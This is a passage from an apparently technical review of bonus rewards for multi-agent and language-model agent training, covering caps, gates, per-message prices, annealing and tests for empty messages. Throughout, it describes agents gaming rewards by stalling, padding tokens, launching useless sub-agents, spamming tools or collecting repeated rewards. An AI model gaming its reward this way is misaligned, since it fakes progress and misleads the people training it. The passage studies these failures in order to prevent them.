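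More importantly, the agents in this table hardly ever reached their goals. Abboud and Gal found that teams of 8 or 16 ARMS agents reached about 0.002 goals per step, or one goal every two 256-step episodes. The agents had learned to move back and forth, stepping onto a waypoint about half the time and collecting the reward again. Like the bicycle, they were rewarded for moving forward but not penalized for moving back.

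Abboud and Gal attribute this to too little exploration. Agents that block each other early in training produce repetitive play, the network learns from that play, and its rewards then reinforce the repetition. When the researchers raised the exploration weight from 0.023 to 0.35, the independent learners reached about 9 goals per episode with 8 agents, 8 with 16 agents and 30 with 32 agents, though results varied widely between runs. Teams of 8 trained with a shared value estimate still reached only about one goal per episode.

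The waypoint reward is part of the problem because agents receive it for every step onto a waypoint, including repeated ones. A network that ranks play in the same order as this reward has the same flaw. The ranking method can fill in the gaps when a reward arrives too rarely, but it can't correct a reward that agents can collect through repetition.

With the higher exploration weight, ARMS agents also collided less on 50 new maps. Teams of 32 had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 with the distance potential and 7.8 without extra reward. The researchers see this as a sign of better coordination. But they counted goals only for ARMS agents, so it isn't clear whether these agents also finished more journeys or avoided some collisions by making less progress.

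## Limiting the bonus: caps, gates, prices and annealing

Potential-based shaping stops agents from gaining reward by repetition, but it has no effect under ordinary GRPO, and a good potential is often hard to design. Simpler limits work with a wider range of training methods. The designer can cap the number of messages that earn the bonus, gate the bonus on task success, subtract reward for each message, or anneal the bonus weight to zero during training.

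The table compares a cap, a gate and a price for the scout and the runner. The bonus is 0.1 per message. Under the gate, a message earns the bonus only if the runner later opens the right door. The price, shown in the last column, replaces the bonus with a penalty of 0.1 per message.

| What the pair does | Bonus, no limit | Cap of one paid message | Gate | Gate and cap | Price only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
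| Opens a random door at once | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sends one useful message, opens the right door | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Sends one random message, opens a random door | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Sends 19 random messages, opens a random door | 1.34 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.12 | −1.15 |
| Sends 19 messages in the code, opens the right door | 1.62 | 0.48 | 1.62 | 0.48 | −0.87 |
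| Sends 20 messages, never opens a door | 1.28 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −1.28 |

### Caps

If the bonus is capped at one message, a pair that knows the code gets the highest return by sending one message and then opening the door. A second message would earn no bonus and delay the prize, lowering the return from 1.05 to 1.00.

The cap still rewards an empty message. A pair without a code gets 0.34 by sending one random symbol before guessing, compared with 0.25 by guessing at once. Sending the symbol gets a higher reward whenever the bonus is above 0.0125, the same threshold as without a cap.

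A higher cap lets the pair stall for longer. If three messages earn the bonus, a trained pair gets 1.14 by sending all three. The cap should therefore be close to the number of messages the task needs. A cap that is slightly too low does less harm than one that is slightly too high, because agents can still send messages that earn no bonus. Suppose the scout had only two symbols and needed two messages to identify one of four doors. After the first message, opening a door is worth 0.5 and waiting for the second is worth 0.95, so a pair with a code would send the second message even if only the prize rewarded it.

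The cap removes the gain from stalling, but without a discount, messages beyond the cap don't lower the pair's return. The pair therefore has no reason to stop sending them unless the designer adds a small price per message.

Caps matter more when agents can earn the bonus many times. Zhang reports that Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5, can use up to 300 sub-agents. If each launch earned a bonus of 0.01, the total could reach 3, three times the reward for solving a task worth 1.

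### Gates

A gate removes the reward for sending messages without ever opening a door. It still needs a cap, because a trained pair can stall by sending 19 messages, then open the right door on the last step and collect every bonus. Giving the bonuses in a lump sum at the end helps a little, since the discount then shrinks them too, but the pair would still do best by sending nine or ten messages.

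With both limits, a small enough bonus also removes the incentive to send empty messages. A pair that guesses after one random message earns (λ + 0.95)/4 on average, and a pair that guesses at once earns 1/4, so the random message raises the average only if λ is above 0.05. At λ = 0.04, the pair averages 0.2475 with a random message, 0.25 with no message, and 0.99 with a useful one.

This design solves the problem of empty messages but loses most of the bonus's help with exploration, because an untrained pair of agents no longer gains by trying the channel. In a harder task, where the agents almost never succeed, they would almost never receive a gated bonus.

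An experiment on search tools tested what happens without a gate. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers was better. Before deciding, the model could search Wikipedia, research papers or medical literature. Its reward was

R = R_verdict + g·λ·R_tool

where R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, R_tool rewards choosing the right search tool, and λ is 0.5. The gate g is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. A model that searches in the right place but reaches the wrong verdict therefore gets 0, instead of the 0.5 it would get without the gate.

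The researchers compared this reward with three alternatives:

- With the verdict reward alone, the model searched lazily. It avoided the tools, wrote shorter responses and judged less accurately.
- Without the gate, the model searched excessively, both during training and in tests.
- With the gate and a weight of 1 instead of 0.5, accuracy changed little. The two versions scored 89.6% and 86.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

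This is fairly direct evidence for both the bonus and the gate, although Hu and colleagues describe the changes in searching without counting searches. The version without the gate may also have differed in another way. They say its reward ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, which implies a penalty for choosing the wrong tool, but they define R_tool as 0 for a wrong choice.

A gate doesn't show whether participation contributed to the success. In this system, a model that already knew the answer would still earn 0.5 by running an unnecessary search. Kim, Tan and Kim tested a fixed tool bonus that was both capped and gated, so an agent could earn it only once per attempt and only with a correct answer. The bonus still drove tool use to about 100%, while accuracy improved only marginally.

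### Speed rewards with a gate and a ceiling

When a bonus depends on a continuous quantity such as speed, the designer can clip it at a maximum value. *ThreadWeaver*, the model that splits its reasoning into parallel branches, combines a clipped bonus with a gate. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns 1 plus

min(0.5·η, 0.2), with η = 1 − L_longest / L_total

L_total is the number of tokens in the whole attempt, and L_longest is the number on its longest path, which determines how long a user waits if the branches run in parallel. The bonus reaches its cap when η is 0.4.

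A model can raise the ratio η by adding useless tokens off the longest path. Suppose an attempt has 5,000 tokens of sequential reasoning and two branches of 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Its longest path is 8,000 tokens out of 10,000, so η is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.1. A third branch of 3,000 useless tokens raises the total to 13,000 and the bonus to 0.19, although the answer arrives no sooner. A fourth such branch would raise the bonus to 0.25, but the clip holds it at 0.2. Clipping therefore limits how much useless branches can increase the bonus, but the first ones still increase it.

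*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the same clipped speed term in a larger reward. It distinguishes subtask branches, which each do a necessary part of the work, from trial branches, which try competing ideas. A wrong answer always receives −1. A correct answer receives 1 plus twice the sum of the clipped speed term, rewards for a larger share of tokens in each kind of branch, and a penalty for a long path. The branch shares and path length are standardized by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and only the speed term is clipped.

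The table shows the effect of the largest reward for trial branches, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. The acceleration ratio is the total number of tokens divided by the number on the longest path:

| Training | Attempts with parallel branches | Acceleration ratio | Tokens on the longest path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 69.3% | 1.27 | 14,100 | 78.3% |
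| With the trial reward | 98.8% | 1.71 | 15,700 | 80.4% |
| With the trial reward and the path penalty | 95.3% | 1.72 | 14,500 | 80.3% |

The trial reward raised the acceleration ratio, but the longest path also grew. Multiplying the averages gives an estimated rise in total tokens from about 18,000 to 27,000. The extra branches may have improved accuracy, but they didn't produce faster answers than supervised training alone. Adding the penalty recovered most of the lost time and barely reduced accuracy. With the largest reward for subtask branches, however, the same penalty lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 78.0%.

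These experiments varied the weights on branches and path length, so they don't show how much the clip itself contributed.

### Prices and the risk of silence

A price per message makes every empty message a loss. For a pair of agents with a code, a useful message raises the return from 0.25 to 0.95, so it is worth sending at any price below 0.70.

The difficulty comes earlier in training. Before a code exists, a message at a price of 0.1 lowers the pair's expected return from 0.25 to 0.14. Training therefore pushes the scout towards silence, and a runner that receives no messages can't learn what they mean. If the scout's symbols lead the runner to the right door with probability q, sending one is worthwhile only if

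0.95q − c > 0.25

where c is the price. The required accuracy is 26% without a price, 37% at a price of 0.1 and 58% at a price of 0.3. Cope and McBurney found a similar gap for speakers that give up reward to signal.

Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed this collapse. Their agents typically shut down communication at the start of learning, before they had learned to construct meaningful messages. The researchers used two remedies:

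- Half of the training episodes had no price, and each agent's observation included a flag showing whether the price applied. Agents could keep communicating in the free episodes and learn a code there.
- If an agent received no new message, it read the last one again. A sender then didn't need to repeat a message to keep its content available.

In a game called Secret, five agents chose among 20 actions at each of 20 steps. Only one action earned a reward, and only one agent knew which. The free episodes were crucial for keeping agents communicating with one choice of network, and they improved results in every other combination the researchers compared. Rereading messages usually helped too, but less than the free episodes did.

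When agents sent messages constantly, each sent 76 per episode, one to each of its four teammates on 19 steps. When they could choose when to send but messages had no price, the informed agent sent 64 and each of the others sent 46. With a price of 0.1, the informed agent sent 6.5 and the others sent zero. The uninformed agents' average reward was then 17.1, compared with 17.9 under constant sending. The task reward alone therefore gave the agents little reason to stop sending useless messages.

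The second game, Predator-Prey, was harder. Ten agents searched a grid of 400 cells for a stationary target, seeing only the cells next to them, and an episode counted as a success if all ten occupied the target's cell at once. The researchers trained the decision to send either by trial and error or by a method that adjusts it directly through the network's gradients. The table shows results for one network design, called TarMAC:

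| Price per message | Training of the decision to send | Successful episodes | Messages per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always sends | 81% | 711 |
| 0.001 | Gradients | 83% | 182 |
| 0.01 | Gradients | 21% | 7 |
| 0.005 | Trial and error | 66% | 72 |
| 0.1 | Trial and error | 31% | 4 |

Agents with no communication succeeded in 14% of episodes. The second row is the basis for the paper's headline result of about 75% fewer messages with no loss of performance. The researchers tested low prices with three network designs and both training methods, and this was the best of the six combinations. In the other five, success fell by 15 to 49 percentage points compared with the same design without a price. The right price also depended on the design. With another network, CommNet, a price of 0.01 gave better results than 0.001.

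A third game tested whether a price teaches agents when to speak. Two agents had to reach destinations that only their partner could see. With a price of 0.2, they sent messages on 29% of steps and finished in 16.4 steps on average. Agents whose messages got through at random on 30% of steps took 22.2 steps, so the price had taught the agents when to send messages. Designers can run the same comparison in other systems. If a method of limiting messages does no better than random silence, it has not taught the agents which messages matter.

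A price can also remove useful messages after the code has formed. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that maximizing the task reward minus a price per message differs from maximizing the task reward first and then removing messages that don't contribute to it. If a message adds 0.05 to the expected task reward but has a price of 0.1, an agent does best to drop it, and the team performs worse.

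Karten and colleagues therefore trained agents without a penalty for communicating. An extra training term encouraged messages from which a network could reconstruct what all the agents saw. Once the agents could communicate, the researchers measured how each message in the vocabulary affected the reward and blocked those that changed it by no more than about 0.001. This removed unnecessary messages without lowering performance or requiring further reinforcement learning. To cut communication further, a designer can train the agents briefly with a penalty, at some loss of task performance. The method suits a learned code whose messages recur, but it would be harder to apply to language models, which rarely write the same sentence twice.

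Toggle, Moonshot's training method for language models, resembles the free episodes of Vijay and colleagues. *Kimi K2.5* reports that training with a fixed token budget can teach a model to cut its reasoning short even when it later has more tokens. Toggle therefore alternates between two phases. In one, the model can use the full token limit. In the other, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits a budget based on the lengths of earlier correct answers to the same problem. The budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. On an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle reduced output by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance, and repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common.

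### Annealing and the reward in Kimi K2.5

An annealed bonus encourages participation early in training and then disappears. Suppose the door game's designer lowers λ steadily from 0.1 to 0 over 10,000 episodes. A pair that has learned the code gains by stalling until λ falls below 0.05, at episode 5,000. A pair without a code gains by sending random messages until λ falls below 0.0125, at episode 8,750. Without a discount, both kinds of pair gain by sending extra messages until λ reaches zero.

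Annealing therefore doesn't prevent the side effects while the bonus lasts. It relies on the task reward making the messages useful before the bonus ends, and on the agents then ceasing to send useless ones, which they may not do.

In Kimi K2.5, the most prominent example, the orchestrator earns two bonuses on top of the task reward. The first, λ₁·r_parallel, rewards launching sub-agents, to counter serial collapse. The second, λ₂·r_finish, rewards the rate at which sub-agents complete their sub-tasks, to counter the spurious parallelism that the first bonus encourages. This favors sub-tasks that sub-agents can complete, but it doesn't rule out trivial ones.

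Both weights fall to zero during training. According to Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K2.5*, this encourages parallelism early on and gradually shifts the focus to task success.

The orchestrator also has a reason to delegate that doesn't depend on the bonus. Moonshot limits critical steps instead of total steps. If an attempt consists of stages t = 1 to T, then

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

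where S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by sub-agent i. Because the sub-agents in a stage work at the same time, only the slowest one counts.

For example, suppose the orchestrator has to research 12 companies and each company takes five steps. It needs one step to launch a group of sub-agents and one to write the answer:

| How the orchestrator divides the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
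|---|---|---|
| Does everything itself | 61 | 61 |
| Four sub-agents with three companies each | 62 | 17 |
| Four sub-agents, one with nine companies and three with one each | 62 | 47 |
| Twelve sub-agents with one company each | 62 | 7 |
| Four sub-agents with three companies each, plus six useless ones that take five steps each | 92 | 17 |

With a limit of 20 critical steps, an orchestrator working alone would run out of steps and lose the task reward, so delegation would remain worthwhile even with both weights at zero. Moonshot also built training tasks that are hard to finish sequentially, such as searches across many sources, and did not tell the model to work in parallel.

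The last row shows a gap in the measure. The six useless sub-agents add 30 steps of computation but no critical steps, because they finish before the slowest useful one. The limit therefore neither encourages nor discourages launching them. Discouraging them would take a penalty on total steps or a cap on launches.

*Kimi K2.5* reports that accuracy and parallelism both rose during training. The trained swarm outscored a single agent on BrowseComp (78.4% to 60.6%) and on WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering (79.0% to 72.7%). These results show that the swarm is useful on search tasks, but not how much the bonus or its annealing contributed.

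The description of the method doesn't give the starting weights, the schedule on which they fall or a formula for r_parallel, all of which another designer would need to copy it. It also doesn't compare the full method with versions that keep the weights constant, omit the bonus or remove the limit on critical steps. The falling weights, the bonus, the limit or the choice of tasks could each account for much of the result.

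### Why a smaller weight may not weaken the bonus

Annealing relies on a smaller bonus weight having a weaker effect on training. This can fail under GRPO because GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose eight attempts all succeed and send 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 messages, with a bonus of λ for each. An attempt with n messages has a reward of 1 + λn. The group's mean is 1 + 4.5λ and its standard deviation is 2.29λ, so the advantage is

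A = λ(n − 4.5) / (2.29λ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is negligible, λ cancels. The attempt with eight messages gets an advantage of 3.5/2.29, or about 1.53, and the attempt with one message gets −1.53, whatever the weight.

The table shows the advantage of the longest attempt when ε is 0.0001:

| Bonus weight | Advantage with the division | Advantage without the division |
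|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.52 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 1.46 | 0.0035 |
| 0.0001 | 1.06 | 0.00035 |
| 0.00001 | 0.28 | 0.000035 |

Reducing the bonus's weight a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, weakens the push towards long attempts by only 30%, and most of the effect remains until the weight is almost zero.

The problem is smaller in groups where some attempts fail. If four attempts succeed and four fail, the task reward alone produces a standard deviation of 0.5, so a small bonus makes little difference. But groups in which every attempt succeeds become more common as the agents improve. If attempts succeed independently, all eight succeed in 0.4% of groups when the success rate is 50%, in 43% when it is 90% and in 85% when it is 98%. The problem therefore grows late in training, when the designer expects annealing to have weakened the bonus.

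*ThreadWeaver*'s developers ran into this problem with their speed reward. When every attempt was correct, the division cancelled the small weight they had given to speed, and the model pursued the speed reward at the expense of correctness. They compared training with and without the division on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Total tokens | Tokens on the longest path |
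|---|---|---|---|
| With the division | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 |
| Without the division | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 |

With the division, the model wrote 43% more tokens and its longest path was longer, so it was slower as well as less accurate. Yet applying the speed reward formula to these averages gives about 0.19 with the division and 0.10 without it. Most of the extra tokens were off the longest path, where they raise the reward without saving time.

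The division may also help explain the results of Hu and colleagues, who trained with it. When every verdict in a group is correct, doubling the weight on tool choice changes nothing, which fits the small effect they found. When every verdict is wrong, an ungated tool reward becomes the only signal, and the division scales it to full strength.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, so that reducing λ₁ and λ₂ weakens their effect. A designer who wants to keep the division can switch the bonus off at a chosen point instead of reducing it gradually.

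A cap also helps, because attempts that have all reached it earn the same bonus. If only the first message in each attempt earns a bonus, eight successful attempts that each send at least one message get identical rewards, and the bonus has no effect. But if seven send a message and one succeeds without sending any, the silent attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the bonus is. Training then discourages silence even when the message wasn't necessary.

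### Matching limits to side effects

Limiting the bonus can only remove incentives that the bonus created. Lazy agents and padding can also come from a shared task reward or a biased judge, so they may persist under a limit.

| Side effect | Cap | Gate on success | Price | Annealing to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty messages | Limits how many earn the bonus | Stops payment only in failed attempts | Discourages them, but may silence useful messages | Ends payment late in training |
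| Padding | Works if the cap applies to length | Little effect in successful attempts | Works if the price applies to length | No effect if a judge favors length |
| Stalling | Removes the gain beyond the cap | Stops it only if the agents never finish | Discourages it | Works once the weight is low enough |
| Lazy agents | No effect | No effect | Can make them worse | They may return when the bonus ends |
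| Spurious parallelism | Limits how many launches earn the bonus | Stops payment only in failed attempts | Works if the price covers all sub-agents' steps | Ends payment late in training |
| Tool spam | Limits how many calls earn the bonus | Stops payment only in failed attempts | Discourages it, but may also deter useful calls | Ends payment late in training |
| Attention-seeking | Limits how many replies earn the bonus | Works only if it makes the task fail | Works only if the price exceeds the value of a reply | Ends payment late in training |

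## Detecting empty participation during training

These limits don't stop every kind of empty participation, so the designer also has to check for it during training. Showing that messages carry information isn't enough, because the receiver can ignore a message even when it reveals exactly what the sender will do next.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), using small neural networks that played matrix games. In each round, two agents saw the rewards for every combination of their actions. One sent a symbol, the other answered with a symbol, and then both acted at once. Each agent had two, four or eight actions, and slightly more symbols than actions. Sending a symbol did not reduce an agent's reward, and the agents' interests only partly coincided.

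When the rewards were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to signal. When the researchers drew new rewards each round, signals seemed to appear. The study compared several measures:

- Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.
- Context independence measures how closely each symbol corresponds to one concept.
- Message entropy measures how random the choice of symbol is.
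- Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action, pooled over all games.
- Causal influence of communication, a variant of the measure behind Jaques and colleagues' influence bonus, also relates the message to the other agent's action, but within each game.

The first three measures suggested communication. With four actions, for example, speaker consistency was 0.476, compared with 0.008 for random messages. But causal influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89% to 99.9% of games, depending on the number of actions. (The reported minimum is the logarithm of the number of symbols, although the published formula gives 0 for an ignored message. A designer who reuses the measure should check this first.)

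The researchers then changed the training to find out where the signals came from. The table shows speaker consistency:

| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets a random symbol instead of the message | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

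The signals persisted even when no message reached the receiver, so they can't have developed because they were useful. The agents' rewards were about the same in all four versions. The signals came from the network's shared layers. To choose actions well, a network has to form different representations of situations that call for different actions. An output layer that uses the same representations to pick symbols then tends to pick different symbols for different actions, even if its weights are random.

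The receivers also had little to gain from listening. The researchers trained a separate network to predict an agent's action. Adding that agent's message to the network's input barely improved the predictions, because the visible rewards already provided the same information.

A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a speaker sends "left" before going left and "right" before going right, each half the time. Each matching pair of message and action has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if they were unrelated. The mutual information is

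2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit

which is the most that two messages can carry. If the listener goes left 70% of the time after either message, the effect on the listener is 0 bits. If "left" raises that probability to 80% and "right" lowers it to 60%, the effect is still only about 0.03 bits. The speaker would earn a full bonus for informative messages in both cases.

Pooling games can cause the opposite error. Suppose the listener should copy the speaker in half the games and do the reverse in the other half, and always gets this right. Within each game, the message completely determines the listener's action, but over all games the listener goes left equally often after each message, so instantaneous coordination is 0.

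### What to record

The designer should log the task reward and the bonus separately, because their sum can hide a failure. In the door game, for example, stalling with random messages raises the sum but lowers the task reward.

The log should also show what the agents did. Zhang proposes recording every launch, delegation, message, tool call, returned result, combination of results and decision to stop. The designer can then plot messages, tokens, sub-agents and tool calls per solved task, including those used in failed attempts. If a team solves 60 of 100 test tasks with 300 messages and later solves 62 with 1,240, it has gone from 5 messages per solved task to 20. Using the same test tasks each time ensures that harder tasks don't explain the increase.

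Token counts should include the receiver's reasoning as well as the messages. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that delivering fewer tokens can require more inference.

The designer should evaluate the agents on the task reward alone and compare them with agents trained without a bonus. This comparison shows whether the bonus improved the outcome, but it doesn't detect waste that leaves the task reward unchanged, such as needless messages in a task without a discount or a time limit.

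### Deleting, shuffling and replacing messages

To find out whether messages matter, the designer has to change them and check whether the outcome changes. But language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so the designer first has to measure this noise, and then count only effects that exceed it. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, had five solvers write messages about a problem for another model to read and combine into an answer. When they ran the reader twice on the same messages, one run was right and the other wrong in 2.1% of comparisons for one model family and 7.3% for another.

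Deleting a message can also disrupt the receiver for reasons unrelated to its content. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks may fail on inputs unlike their training data, so removing even a useless message could hurt performance. They recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel. Replacing the message with neutral text of the same length is a check that takes less compute. For a group of messages that had seemed helpful, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy was 25.5 percentage points higher with the message than without it and 20.0 points higher than with neutral text, so the content accounted for most of the benefit.

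Shuffling gives each receiver a message from a different task. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies messages made of numbers instead of words, combines shuffling with three other controls that replace the message with zeros, random numbers of similar size and spread, or the receiver's own message. These controls show whether the receiver reacts to the content or just to getting some input.

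In *LatBridge* (2026), where models also exchange internal states, replacing messages with those from similar problems cut accuracy on mathematics from 22.7% to 0.4% for one family of receivers. This shows that the receivers depended on the content, but because a message about the wrong problem can mislead them, measuring how much the messages helped also requires a run without messages.

An effect on only one part of a task may not show up in the overall score. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) scored coordination separately from basic tasks and found that communication was critical for coordination. Removing the agents' reasoning was the only change that lowered both scores for both models tested.

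### When a changed answer means little

A message can change a model's answers without adding useful information. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and an irrelevant message turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 60%, but always picking the better of the two answers would score 70%. That 10-point difference can look like evidence that the message is useful.

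Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, measured how much of this potential gain can be reproduced without relevant content. They reordered the answer options or supplied a message written for another question, matching these changes to real messages so that both altered answers equally often. The irrelevant changes reproduced a median of 76% of the potential gain.

They also tested how many messages a receiver could skip when it was already confident. In four settings where text messages improved accuracy, a receiver that skipped 59% to 80% of them lost only an estimated 5% to 24% of the improvement. A channel can therefore be useful even if most of its messages are empty.

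### Duplicates, harmful messages and useful mistakes

Deleting one message at a time can underestimate the value of messages that overlap. *MUTE* (2026) points out that two messages with identical information each appear worthless in this test, because the other still delivers the information. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents with the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent loses nothing, but removing all three loses all 14 points. The Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds over every order in which the team could form, gives each agent 14/3, or about 4.7. The designer should delete similar messages together as well as separately. A duplicate is also useful if the other copy might get lost.

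Some messages have a strong effect but make the result worse. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model its own evidence and compared its answers with and without another model's draft. Across five receiving models and five sets of tasks, the draft led receivers to abandon 297 of the 2,667 answers they got right alone (11.1%), and up to 32% in the worst combination. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the receiver had copied the draft's specific mistake.

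They then reversed the draft's conclusion and kept most of its wording. In all 11 combinations they tested, accuracy fell when a right conclusion became wrong and rose when a wrong one became right. A second attempt without the draft caused far fewer errors. On database tasks, one model changed 17 right answers to wrong ones with the draft and 2 without it. These harmful drafts would score highly on a measure of influence alone. Removing correct drafts lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points, so deleting every draft isn't the solution.

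A message can also contain a wrong answer and still help. In one problem from Yang and colleagues, all five messages gave wrong answers, but one included a useful formula. The reader was right in 13 of 40 attempts with all five messages and in none of 20 without the one containing the formula. With that message kept and a different one removed, the reader was right in 19 of 20. So checking whether each message is correct doesn't reveal its effect, though such cases may be rare. The researchers retested 73 wrong-answer messages that had seemed helpful. Only 34 passed, and the average effect was about a third of the original estimate, so the designer should confirm any striking result with new runs.

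### Counterfactual credit for a single message

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the 84 works in Zhang's May 2026 collection that explicitly estimates what individual messages contribute by testing alternatives. Its method, C3, returns the team to the moment before a message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and runs the rest of the task several times with each. An alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average for the others.

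Suppose an agent writes four plans and its partner makes four attempts with each, succeeding 4, 2, 2 and 0 times. The first plan has an average reward of 1 and the others average 1/3, so its credit is +0.67. The two middle plans get a credit of 0 and the last gets −0.67.

A message can get a credit of 0 without being empty. If all four plans contained the same essential fact and worked equally well, they would all get 0, because C3 compares them with each other. Deleting the message shows whether having one helped at all.

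Chen and colleagues tested how accurately C3 ranks messages in a team of two agents that solve mathematics problems. With four runs per message, its rankings correlated at 0.69 with those from a separate set of 16 runs per message. Rankings from two sets of 16 runs correlated at 0.73, so C3 came close to the best possible result. A network trained on the same data to predict the value of messages reached only 0.29.

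C3 works less well early in a long chain. The researchers split the repeated runs for the first agent's messages into two halves and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its alternative messages hardly differ in value. C3 also needs a complete record of everything that affects the later agents. If a website changes or an agent has unrecorded memory, the rerun no longer matches the original situation.

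Training with C3 raised the pair's score on MATH500 to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for training that gave every message the team's overall score. Both teams were limited to 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048, the untrained model scored 88.5% and the C3-trained model scored 89.5%, so much of the gain at 512 tokens may come from learning to work within a short limit.

The study also shows why average effects can mislead. The researchers deleted the first agent's plan in a three-agent team on 52 problems where the plan had a relatively large influence and different plans led to different results. Deletion lowered the success rate by only 0.02 on average, but the rate on individual problems changed by an average of 0.20 in one direction or the other. Some of this is sampling noise, but the effects of helpful and harmful plans can also cancel out in the average.

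### Many sub-agents running at once

Language-model teams need measures of delegation as well as messages. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems across eight tasks. The orchestrators couldn't use tools or solve the problems themselves, so they had to delegate. The benchmark has two measures of parallel work:

parallelism rate = Σ nₖΔtₖ / Σ Δtₖ

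parallelism gain = (T_model + T_tool) / T_wall

nₖ is the number of sub-agents running during interval k, and Δtₖ is the length of that interval. The rate is therefore the average number of sub-agents running while at least one is active. T_model and T_tool are the total durations of all model calls and all tool calls, respectively, and T_wall is the elapsed wall-clock time.

Suppose four sub-tasks take 15 seconds each and the orchestrator needs another 20 seconds to plan and combine the results:

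| How the sub-agents work | Rate | Total call time | Actual time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1 | 80 s | 80 s | 1.0 |
| All four at once | 4 | 80 s | 35 s | 2.3 |
| All launched at once, but each waits for the one before | 2.5 | 80 s | 80 s | 1.0 |
| All four at once, plus four that repeat their work | 8 | 140 s | 35 s | 4.0 |

In the third row, several sub-agents count as running at once but save no time, because the rate includes sub-agents that are waiting. The last row shows that the gain is flawed, since repeating the work raises it from 2.3 to 4.0 although the answer arrives no sooner. A safer measure is the time a sequential run would take without duplicates, divided by the actual time, which gives 2.3 in both cases.

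In the benchmark, Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, but it gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that time savings depend on how well the orchestrator organizes the work. The possibility that redundant calls inflated some of the gains can't be ruled out from the formula.

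Spending more didn't reliably improve performance on five of the eight tasks. A judge model also rated the orchestrators lower at combining results than at dividing or delegating the work, so some useful reports may never have influenced the answer.

The researchers also compared a swarm with a single agent that could spend the same amount of money revising its work. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on long writing tasks, the single agent scored 26.2 normally and 31.3 with the larger budget, while the swarm scored 40.5. The swarm also scored higher on two of the other three tasks. However, its sub-agents could use six different models, so dividing the work may not account for the whole advantage.

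### From symptom to confirming test

The table starts from what a designer might see in the logs. A designer can predict one of the causes without an experiment, because communication can't add information if every agent starts with the same prompt (*PACE*, 2026).

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward rises but task reward doesn't | The agents are collecting the bonus without doing better at the task | Compare task success with that of agents trained without the bonus |
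| Messages or tokens per solved task rise | Empty messages or padding | Replace the extra text with neutral text of the same length |
| Messages predict the sender's actions, but the team does no better than without a channel | The sender's network produces signals as a by-product | Change the message and measure the receiver's action probabilities |
| Shuffling messages changes nothing | The receiver ignores them or already has the information | Hide the receiver's other source of the information and shuffle again |
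| Deleting any one message changes nothing | Several messages contain the same information | Delete the similar messages together |
| Messages change many answers but not accuracy | Irrelevant text changes answers, or help and harm cancel out | Send messages from other tasks, and count improvements and errors separately |
| Right answers become wrong after a message | The receiver copies the sender's mistake | Reverse the message's conclusion |
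| Long discussions don't improve the answer | The agents have nothing new to tell each other | Give them different information, or compare them with a single agent on the same token budget |
| One agent writes little or repeats its partner | A lazy agent | Suppress attention to its turns and measure the change in its partner's next step |
| Many sub-agents run at once but time doesn't fall | They wait for each other or repeat work | Compare actual time with a sequential run, then remove duplicates |
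| Tool calls rise but accuracy doesn't | The agent ignores the results | Swap the results for unrelated text |

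## Checking which habits outlast the bonus

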